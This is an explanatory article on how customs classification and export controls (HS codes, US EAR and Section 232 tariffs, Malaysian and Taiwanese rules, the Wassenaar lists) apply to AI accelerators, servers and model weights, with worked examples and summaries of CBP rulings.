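# Customs and export controls on AI chips, servers and model weights

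## What do customs and export controls do with AI hardware and models?

Customs law and export control law are separate sets of rules that a state applies to things crossing its border. Customs officers classify and inspect goods and collect duty on them. Export control officials decide what may leave the country, who may have it and how it may be used. Both systems matter to AI because training and running large models takes specialised hardware, most of which is made in Taiwan and sold worldwide. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced hardware to China since 2022, so part of this trade now needs official permission, and smugglers move some hardware without that permission.

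### The goods

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that can carry many billions of transistors. An accelerator is one or more chips in a single package that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of the work in a neural network. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres. A server is a computer that runs in a data centre and does work for other machines. An AI server often holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and fans. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers. Nvidia sells the GB200 NVL72 as a whole rack, with 72 accelerators connected by links so fast that they work almost as one machine. An accelerator can therefore cross a border on its own, on a circuit board, inside a server or inside a full rack.

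Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The weights and the architecture, which determines how those numbers are combined, make up the working model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several rules on weights use 10^26 operations as a threshold. A chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. It would take a steady flow of smuggled servers, not just a few, to make much difference at that scale.

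Almost everything on this list is a dual-use item, meaning a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Indonesian Customs' *Strategic Trade Control Enforcement* (2021), a set of training slides for officers, adds that such items are often in ordinary trade but need a permit. The same AI server can choose which products an online shop displays or train a model that helps an army plan cyberattacks, and its casing does not show which use is intended.

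### Two sets of questions

A customs officer needs to know what a shipped item is, what it is worth and where it was made. A licensing officer needs to know how capable the item is, who will have it and what they will use it for. The table compares the two systems, using the United States and Malaysia as examples.

| | Customs | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Revenue, trade statistics, keeping out prohibited goods | National security, foreign policy, non-proliferation |
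| US agency | Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for dual-use items |
| Malaysian agency | Royal Malaysian Customs Department | Strategic Trade Controller, in the trade ministry |
| List of goods | The Harmonized System (HS), a worldwide set of product codes | National control lists, with technical thresholds |
| Main US penalties | For a fraudulent import entry, a civil penalty of up to the domestic value of the goods (Tariff Act of 1930) | For a wilful violation, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine (Export Control Reform Act of 2018) |

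Customs duties depend on a product's tariff heading, origin and value, and a chip's power matters little, as a recent tariff proposal shows. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative published draft duties on goods from Taiwan, at 15% in the main version and up to 25% in the fallback. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that complete servers are excluded, under the same four-digit HS heading as laptops, and get the same treatment. Power supplies and cooling fans inside a finished server would therefore escape the new duty, but the same parts shipped separately would be exempt only if they were for civil aircraft.

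Export controls treat AI servers very differently from laptops. The US rules on dual-use exports, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sort items by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips have their own entry, 3A090, with thresholds for processing performance. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence, which is official permission for a particular transaction, only if the item itself, the destination, the recipient or the use triggers a requirement. A shop in Kuala Lumpur can order ordinary laptops without a licence, but a Malaysian company now needs one to order a thousand top-end accelerators.

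Export control agencies rely on customs at the border, where they have few people and customs departments have many. The World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body that maintains the HS, gives customs a central role in enforcing what it calls strategic trade controls. WCO's *Strategic Trade Control Enforcement Programme (STCE)* traces that work to a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction, and acknowledges that dual-use goods are especially hard to oversee. Global Partnership's *Where there's a will, there's a way* explains that technical specifications define many controlled items, and these appear in the product's technical documents but not in the customs papers or on a scanner screen. The WCO has tried to help with a guide for officers, and WCO's *The updated 2023 version of the STCE Implementation Guide is available* (2024) describes an annex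 that matches strategic goods to HS codes. Officers can use the annex to decide which shipments to check more closely, but not to find out how fast the chip inside is.

### One server from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a factory in Taiwan has built a server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators for a company that runs a data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia is a realistic destination because it has attracted nearly US$100 billion in investment as a data-centre hub since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

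The US government is the first with a say, although the server never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US jurisdiction covers advanced chips and servers made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in plants that are themselves products of it, whatever their destination. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. If the buyer is a Malaysian firm, the seller needs a US *export licence* before the server leaves Taiwan.

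Under US law, this trip is a reexport, a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as a crate of accelerators flown from California to Kuala Lumpur. Taiwan treats the server's departure as an export under its own law, and complying with one country's rules does not excuse anyone from the other's.

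Taiwan's own controls have lagged behind. In June 2026, Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* reported that Taiwan did not consider unauthorised exports of AI chips to China a crime. Prosecutors nonetheless charged nine people in August over servers sent to China, alleging that some of them set up fake websites and falsified information to get around the restrictions (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). By October the government planned to put AI servers and the latest chips on its control list, with up to five years in prison for smuggling them (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) links the plan to a trade agreement with Washington and describes it as aligning with the US direct product rule. In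 early December the economy ministry was still working on the wider controls (鉅亨網, *晶片禁運*).

The seller also checks the buyer. According to AP's summary of the Taiwanese prosecutors' document, company staff must visit the site of any customer that orders more than eight high-end AI servers. A visit can expose a buyer that exists only as a website, but it depends on the honesty of the staff who make it, and one of the nine defendants is an Nvidia manager.

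When the server reaches the airport in Taiwan, the exporter files an *export declaration* with customs, listing the product code, quantity, value and destination. An officer can compare the declaration with any licence, or open the crate.

The plane lands at Kuala Lumpur, and the crate goes into the airport's free-trade zone, where goods can be stored, change hands and leave again without import duty. If the crate is only passing through Malaysia to another country, it is in transit. If a handler moves it from one aircraft to another for the onward leg, that is transshipment, though people who write about chip smuggling often use the word for any routing through a third country. A server that spends a night in Kuala Lumpur between flights on its way from Taipei to Shanghai is both in transit and being transshipped.

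Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a Strategic Trade Permit to export, transship or move high-performance AI chips of US origin in transit, according to *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement by the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI). The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic items at the time, so the ministry relied on a catch-all clause. The clause requires traders who know or have reason to suspect that an unlisted item will serve a restricted activity to notify the authorities at least 30 days before it moves. The clause originated in non-proliferation policy. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes the directive's purpose as restricting chips that may be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction.

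A free-trade zone offers relief from duty but not from export control. In the US, the EAR likewise apply to goods in free-trade zones and to goods in transit through the country. A stopover does not change the legal destination either, so a server shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai is a reexport to China however long it stops in Kuala Lumpur. One shipment can break both customs and export control rules. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officers found 30 AI servers in the airport zone that someone had declared as electric components and was about to send on without the required permit. The false description, a customs offence, served to hide the missing permit, an export control offence.

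The server in this example stays in Malaysia, so it leaves the zone through an *import entry*. The importer states the heading, value and origin, and customs officers use these to calculate the *duty* and any tax. The 2025 permit does not apply here because it covers only chips that leave the country or pass through it.

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the country could not enforce the new US rules because it did not know who was importing the chips, and that he had asked Washington for a list. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that neither regulators nor customs officials had complete records of Nvidia's data-centre customers in the country. Every import entry names an importer, but one plausible explanation is that this importer may be a reseller or a freight agent, and that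 the heading on the form also covers many ordinary computers. The form contains enough information to charge duty, but identifying the end user requires other records.

The last step is an *end-use check*, which takes place after delivery. BIS may send officials abroad to verify that a shipment is at the location given in the paperwork. It coordinates these checks with other US agencies and follows the host country's law as far as possible. Malaysia can also conduct its own investigations. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) describes the trade ministry and the customs department working together to establish whether chips that two companies had imported later left the country.

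Two things can go wrong at this stage without the server crossing another border. The operator may sell it to another local company. Under US rules, this is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Or the operator may keep the server and rent out its computing power. Since November 2026, a licence requirement applies where a data centre will give a company headquartered in China access to a significant volume of advanced computing power, even if the centre takes on that customer years after the hardware arrived.

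### Exports without a shipment

Model weights are intangible data that can leave a country over a cable. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive and takes less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. No carrier files a manifest for such a transfer and no one submits a declaration, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Even if a traveller carries the weights out on a drive, an officer looking at it would not see that it holds model weights.

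On paper, export controls cover more than physical shipments. The US definition of an export includes transmission, so a company that sends controlled technology from Oregon to Malaysia by file transfer has exported it. Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide to how states build export control systems, lists technical assistance, brokering and financing alongside export, import and transit among the activities that a system covers. Controls can therefore apply to a broker in Singapore who arranges a sale of servers from Taiwan to a third country without handling them.

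The definition of an export also covers deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the exporting country. If an engineer at a Californian chip company shows controlled design files to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, US law counts that as an export to China, even though both are in the same office. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the form that machines run.

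Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if it has end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. An American company can keep an encrypted backup of controlled software in a Malaysian data centre on these terms. But it needs authorisation before knowingly giving the decryption key to someone who would need a licence for the software itself.

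## How does customs classify AI chips, servers and software?

The product code on an export declaration or import entry identifies the type of machine being shipped but gives customs officers very little information about its computing power.

### How an HS code works

The Harmonized System (HS) arranges traded goods in a tree. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Countries that use the HS share those six digits and can add more. In the US code 8471.50.0150, for example, chapter 84 covers machinery, heading 8471 covers computers (officially "automatic data processing machines") and subheading 8471.50 covers processing units. The United States added the last four digits, which here mean "other".

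The importer picks the code, and customs can correct it. Both must follow the same rules of interpretation, which start from the wording of the headings and the legal notes to each chapter. An incomplete article gets the code of the complete one if it already has that article's essential character. Customs officers classify goods as they are when they reach the border, so the same accelerator can have three different codes, depending on what it is mounted in.

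| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8542 | Integrated circuits | A bare accelerator, not yet on a board |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | A circuit board for a server, or a chassis without its processors |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | A complete AI server or rack |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units, apart from storage, input and output | A control or adapter unit |

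Laptops have their own subheading, 8471.30, for portable computers with a keyboard and a screen. A server usually has neither built in.

A company that is unsure about a code can ask CBP for a ruling before shipping. CBP publishes these rulings, which are the best evidence of how US customs treats AI hardware. However, each ruling covers only one product and relies on the importer's description of it.

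### Nvidia's GB300 rack

Pegatron Technology Texas, part of a Taiwanese electronics group, wanted to import Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 into the United States from Mexico. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) responded with ruling NY N359764, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). The rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, two ordinary processors and up to 480 gigabytes of memory. Workers in Mexico fit trays shipped from Taiwan into a rack with a cooling system, add a power module and a network switch, connect the cables and test the result.

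The classification was easy. The importer proposed 8471.50.0150 and CBP agreed, which made the general rate of duty free.

For extra duties aimed at particular countries, CBP determines the country of origin by substantial transformation, meaning whether a process has produced an article with a new name, character or use. CBP found that the trays give the rack its character, because they do the essential processing, and that the work in Mexico does not turn them into something new. The rack is therefore Taiwanese for these duties, even though it is finished in a Mexican factory. By the same reasoning, it would probably count as Taiwanese under the draft US duties of November 2026, and only the exclusion for complete servers would exempt it.

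The rack still qualified under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has its own origin rules. A product with foreign parts can often qualify if the parts enter the region under one code and the finished product has another. The rack could not qualify this way because the trays and the finished rack both fall under 8471.50. But the agreement also has a short list of goods that count as originating whenever they arrive from another member country, including "digital processing units" of subheading 8471.50. CBP decided that the trays and the rack are both digital processing units.

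So the same rack counts as Taiwanese under one set of rules and North American under another. Since the ordinary duty was already zero, USMCA status saves the importer money only if USMCA goods are exempt from some other charge. CBP did not rule on whether additional duties applied.

### One code for very different machines

Three days later CBP gave the same ten digits to a Dell PowerEdge R7625, in ruling N360000, *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). This general-purpose server holds up to two processors and up to six GPUs, and its uses include AI, databases and data analytics. The classification did not depend on how many GPUs were inside or how fast they were. Later in April, CBP also put gaming PCs from Canada under 8471.50.0150, in *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026), so a gaming PC can have the same ten-digit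 code as a rack with 72 of Nvidia's top accelerators.

An AI machine imported without its processors can be classified as computer parts. *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), a CBP ruling, covers a chassis that SambaNova Systems, a Californian maker of AI hardware, was importing from China. The chassis had circuit boards, power supplies and fans, but would get its two AI processors, memory, firmware and interface cards only after import. SambaNova proposed the code for printed circuit assemblies, which CBP rejected because the chassis was more than a circuit board. CBP also found that the complete machine would count as a computer unit, but that the chassis could not work without the missing pieces. It chose 8473.30.5100, for other computer parts. That code carried no general duty, but a separate 25% duty on Chinese goods applied.

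In September 2025, CBP classified a very different product under 8473.30.5100 in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). The box contains Nvidia's RTX 5090, a powerful consumer GPU, and plugs into a desktop or laptop to speed up games and AI software. The same code can therefore cover both an AI machine without its processors and a box bought mainly for its processor.

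Customs distinguishes some racks by their contents. CBP classified an empty steel cabinet for a data centre as furniture, under 9403.10.0040, in *The tariff classification and country of origin of computer server cabinets* (2026). It classified another server rack as storage units, under 8471.70.9000, in *The tariff classification, country of origin marking* (2024). But none of these codes separates racks that do AI processing from racks that do other processing.

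An officer who sees 8471.50 on a form therefore cannot tell from the code alone whether the shipment holds AI chips. The declared value and weight are better clues, since a GB300 rack costs millions of dollars and weighs over a tonne. These clues are weaker for a single eight-GPU server, and they help only if the declaration is honest.

The next edition of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028, but it seems unlikely to solve this. The changes the WCO has publicised mostly concern other goods, such as medical supplies and plastic waste, and there is no clear sign of a separate code for AI servers. A lasting code would be hard to write because the WCO revises the HS only every five or six years, and a speed threshold that picked out AI servers today might cover ordinary computers by the next revision. A country that did not want to wait could create its own code by adding digits after the sixth.

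### The US chip tariff of January 2026

The United States has instead put performance thresholds into another part of its tariff schedule. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. President Trump used it to impose a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and products containing them from 15 January 2026, in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

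The duty covers goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 only if they are, or contain, a logic chip within one of two performance bands. Each band sets limits on two measures from US export controls. One is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The other is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

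The proclamation does not name any chips, but *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, identifies Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as the likely targets. The manufacturers' published specifications support this.

| | Nvidia H200 (SXM version) | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 8 bits, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 2,615 |
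| TPP (speed × 8) | 15,832 | 20,920 |
| TPP band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 20,800 to 21,100 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s |
| Bandwidth band | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s |

Nvidia also advertises twice this speed for the H200, but that figure depends on skipping zeros in the calculation, and the tariff rules do not count it.

The bands also have upper limits, so the duty doesn't apply to Nvidia's fastest chips. The B300, with a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, is outside both bands. The duty doesn't cover the older H100 either, because its memory is too slow, though it has the same TPP as the H200. The H200 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H200, is also outside the bands, with a TPP of about 13,400. Heading 8542 is not on the list, so an importer who correctly enters a bare chip there would not pay the duty.

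Bands this narrow make more sense as a way to collect money on sales to China than as a way to protect American chip factories. Trump had said that the government would receive 25% of those sales. White & Case explains that, under the new licensing policy, H200s made abroad must enter the United States for independent testing before they can go to China, and the duty applies when they enter. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose an import duty. Importers can normally recover most of the duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) points out that companies bringing in chips for re-export to China must therefore pay the duty as well as meet the licensing conditions.

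Chips that stay in the United States are mostly exempt. The exemptions cover:

- US data centres
- repairs and replacements in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer products outside data centres, such as gaming computers
- civil industrial uses outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the US public sector
- any other use that the Commerce Secretary decides will strengthen the US technology supply chain

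A "data centre" here means a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, enough to run tens of thousands of accelerators. A small company with a server room would have to qualify another way, perhaps as a startup.

Importers must now give a second code for every product under the three subheadings. Heading 9903.79.01 is for goods that owe the 25% duty, 9903.79.02 is for goods outside the bands, and 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 are for the exempt uses. Customs therefore has to consider who will use a chip and for what, much as a licensing officer does. According to White & Case, the instructions do not specify what proof an importer needs, though CBP requires documents on actual end use under similar rules.

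The extra code could help an officer find a shipment of H200s. It does not help with the newest hardware, because a GB300 rack is too fast for the bands and would go under 9903.79.02, the same code as a gaming PC that is too slow for them.

### How much the tariff collects, and what may replace it

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected no meaningful amount of the new duty on them. Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centres, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Machines with Nvidia's newest chips are outside the bands and would not owe the duty even without the exemption. If the figure follows the customs category, it also includes some ordinary servers and PCs.

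The same doubt applies to an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that removing the exemption would cause losses of $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs (reported in Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Losses that large would be hard to explain if the 25% rate applied only to H200s and MI325Xs, and are more plausible if it applies to data-centre hardware in general.

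The January proclamation set out a second phase, with broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in US production. The Commerce Secretary also had to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the existing duty. Stan found that the report was still unpublished in late August. That month the administration was considering a tariff that would cover servers, laptops and games consoles and might end the data-centre exemption (Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Exemptions might depend on a company's investment in US chipmaking (Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*). In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that a broad tariff was coming and that companies committed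 to US manufacturing would be exempt (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

Taiwan has already negotiated terms for such a tariff. Under its January 2026 agreement with Washington, according to National Law Review, a Taiwanese company building a US chip plant could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the plant was complete.

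By early December the broad tariff was still a plan. Trump had just warned that companies without US factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. Lee also describes a separate US proposal for duties of up to 25% on Korean goods, based partly on Korea's large share of the memory-chip market. Those duties exclude semiconductors, among other goods, because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026) in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*. Many chips may therefore face neither duty unless the second phase takes effect.

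An importer of a GB300 rack currently has little to gain from a different code, because 8471.50 is duty-free. A 25% tariff on all servers would add $750,000 in duty to a $3 million rack and give companies a strong reason to argue about whether trays, boards and half-finished racks are "servers" or "parts".

### Software on a disc and software over a cable

Software on a disc, tape or memory stick enters a country as a physical good under heading 8523, which covers such media whether blank or recorded. Valuing it is harder, because the program may be worth thousands of times more than the disc. A 1984 international decision, which a WTO committee later confirmed, lets a country count only the value of the medium if the paperwork separates it from the value of the software. The decision excludes semiconductors and articles that contain them, so by its terms a solid-state drive full of model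 weights would not qualify. This may matter little in practice, because many countries charge no duty on these media.

The US tariff schedule does not treat telecommunications transmissions, including downloaded software, as goods. WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and regularly renewed the promise. ThePrint notes that this moratorium covers more trade as streaming and e-books replace discs and printed books.

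The moratorium, which covered software, expired on 30 March 2026 at the end of the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon (World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Most members wanted to renew it, but they could not agree on the length of the extension (Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*). The conference chair said "we ran out of time" (Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban*, 2026). The WTO's General Council met again in October and took no decision on the matter (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

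Some countries have tried to keep a ban among themselves through a separate agreement on electronic commerce, which has 67 participants and includes a commitment not to charge these duties. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that other members have blocked its recognition as a WTO agreement. The United States argued in October that the WTO's director-general therefore had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the treaty documents. The European Union disagreed.

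A government outside that agreement could now try to tax a downloaded model without breaking the moratorium, although other trade agreements might still forbid it. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) considers immediate duties unlikely because they would be hard to apply. Tariff codes are easy to create, and in 2018 Indonesia added them for software and other digital products sent electronically, at a rate of zero. But to collect a duty on model weights, customs would also need to know that a transfer had happened, who received the file and what it was worth.

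## Which AI items do the Wassenaar Arrangement and national dual-use lists cover?

Export control lists can define a product by its speed, which customs codes rarely do. Many national dual-use lists take most of their text from the list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decide together what to control but each run their own controls. Very few entries on the agreed list fit modern AI chips, and none covers model weights. Russia is a member and has blocked most new technology entries since 2022, so the EU, the UK and others have started adding AI items to their own lists without waiting for agreement.

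### How the Arrangement works

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Any member could block another's sale of a listed item to the bloc. CoCom closed in 1994. Two years later, 33 states, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no official target country. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026) says the Arrangement's purpose is to promote transparency and responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use goods, to prevent "destabilising accumulations".

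The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists the 42 members. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, which together make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, as well as India, Türkiye and Russia. China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore are not members, so a server can travel from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without passing through a member state.

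Wassenaar members maintain a Munitions List, with 22 categories of military goods, and a List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies, with nine categories. The dual-use list has "sensitive" and "very sensitive" subsets, which call for more care and reporting. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks entries from these subsets with the codes WS and WVS.

Members decide by consensus, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains, so any one of them can block a new entry, a deletion, a looser threshold or a new member. The Arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty. Each state puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, and the small secretariat in Vienna cannot inspect anyone or impose penalties. Members tell each other about some of the licences they refuse, but a refusal by Japan does not oblige Germany to refuse the same buyer.

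### The entries nearest to AI

Each entry on the Wassenaar dual-use list has a category number and a letter. Category 3 is electronics, Category 4 is computers, and Category 5 is telecommunications and information security. The letter A stands for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means know-how. EU and US codes follow the same pattern, so the US entry for advanced chips, 3A090, starts with 3A.

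*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the full EU list. Entries with numbers such as 3A001 come from Wassenaar. EU states adopted the entries numbered in the 500s, such as 3A501, without waiting for unanimity.

The agreed entry that sounds most relevant, 3A001.a.9, consists only of the words "Neural network integrated circuits", with no threshold or definition. Read literally, it could cover the small AI processor in a phone. Governments do not seem to read it that way, since the EU would have had little need for a new entry on fast AI chips if this one already covered them.

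Category 4 has a similar entry for "neural computers", which the list defines as devices designed to mimic neurons, with hardware that can change the weights and number of its own connections based on past data. Some experimental machines fit this definition. An ordinary GPU does not fit it well, because it stores a model's weights as numbers in memory and software changes them.

The list better covers the tools and know-how for making chips. Entry 3B001 covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Entry 3D006 covers certain design software for chips with the newest type of transistor. Entry 3E002 covers technology for developing processor cores with certain features, such as producing more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results per cycle. A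 company may therefore need a licence to export the design know-how for a chip but not the finished chip.

Some entries can apply to an AI server for reasons unrelated to AI. Category 5 covers many products that encrypt data, with broad exceptions for mass-market goods. Entry 4A003.g covers equipment for linking computers at more than 2 gigabytes per second per link. Links in AI data centres are usually faster than that, but the entry excludes internal connections and ordinary network controllers.

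### Why Adjusted Peak Performance misses AI chips

The main threshold for computers is in 4A003.b, which covers a digital computer with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). Wassenaar members agreed on this measure in December 2005, and BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US rules in place of an older count of theoretical operations per second. The formula adds up the processors in a computer:

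APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor.

The Nvidia B300, the accelerator in the example server, has a published 64-bit speed of about 1.3 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.9, the higher factor, gives an APP of about 1.2 WT. The older H200 has a 64-bit speed of up to 67 trillion operations per second, which gives 60.3 WT.

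Both are below 70, but the list controls computers, and a server holds several accelerators. The rules add processors together if they are designed to work as a group and the hardware lets each one access the others' memory directly. Nvidia's links between accelerators provide this access, so all eight in a server probably count together.

| | Server with eight H200s | Server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
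| 64-bit speed per accelerator, trillion operations per second | 67 | about 1.3 |
| APP of the eight accelerators | 482 WT | about 9 WT |
| Above the 70 WT threshold? | Yes | No |
| 8-bit speed per accelerator, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | about 4,500 |

The B300 is more than twice as fast as the H200 at the 8-bit arithmetic that AI companies use heavily, yet its rating under the measure is about fifty times lower. The server's ordinary processors add only a few WT. With the lower factor of 0.3, the H200 server would still reach about 161 WT, so the result would not change.

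APP made sense for the supercomputers of 2005. Simulations of aircraft or nuclear weapons often need 64-bit precision because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, and an 8-bit multiplier takes up far less of a chip than a 64-bit one. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit capacity from the B300 and used the space for low-precision arithmetic. The official rules assign a rate of zero to a chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, so its APP is zero however fast it trains models.

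APP also leaves out most of a large AI cluster's computing power, because the rules do not add up processors connected through a local area network. If ten thousand accelerators are in servers on such a network, each server counts as a separate computer, even if they are all training one model.

Lowering the threshold far enough to cover a B300 server would also cover ordinary scientific machines that are much less useful for AI. The fix is to count low-precision arithmetic, as the US chip tariff does with its TPP measure.

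### Do any entries cover model weights?

No entry names model weights or sets a threshold for the compute used to train a model. Weights could still fall under an entry for software or technology, depending on how the lists define those terms and on two general notes that apply across the categories.

The General Technology Note controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, even if someone could also use that technology for an unlisted item. A chatbot's weights are not required to build or operate any listed machine, because an AI server works just as well with another model or with none.

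The General Software Note works the other way and overrides the software entries. It releases:

- software that shops or websites sell without restriction and that buyers can install without much help
- software "in the public domain"
- the minimum machine-readable code needed to install, run or repair an item whose export the authorities have already approved

The retail exemption does not apply to encryption products.

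The lists define software as programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. Model weights are data that a separate program reads, so it is doubtful whether they are software on their own. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) reports that the 2025 EU update added "algorithms" to the examples of technical data. This makes it slightly easier to argue that weights are technology, but to be controlled as technology they would still have to be required for something on the list.

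A specialised model might qualify. Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, which is code that gets past a device's protections to extract data or take control. If a company trained a model specifically to write such code and packaged it as a tool, a licensing officer could reasonably apply this entry to it. A general model that is good at hacking was not specially designed for that purpose. The same reasoning applies to a model built as part of controlled chip-design software.

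The public-domain exclusion would make it very hard to control open-weight models even under a new entry. Technology or software is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright does not count as a restriction. Weights that anyone can download and pass on would normally meet this test, but weights under a licence that forbids users to share the files might not.

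In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a new control for the weights of certain advanced closed models, evidently because the US government thought existing entries were not enough.

### What members have agreed since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members had to negotiate technology controls with a country that many of them were trying to cut off from technology. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes progress as "effectively stalled" by Russia's veto of new dual-use listings since 2022. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also attributes the failure to agree on several additions to a Russian veto, but finds that members still agreed on incremental updates.

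At the 2025 plenary, held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair's statement mentions no change on AI chips, chipmaking tools or quantum computers.

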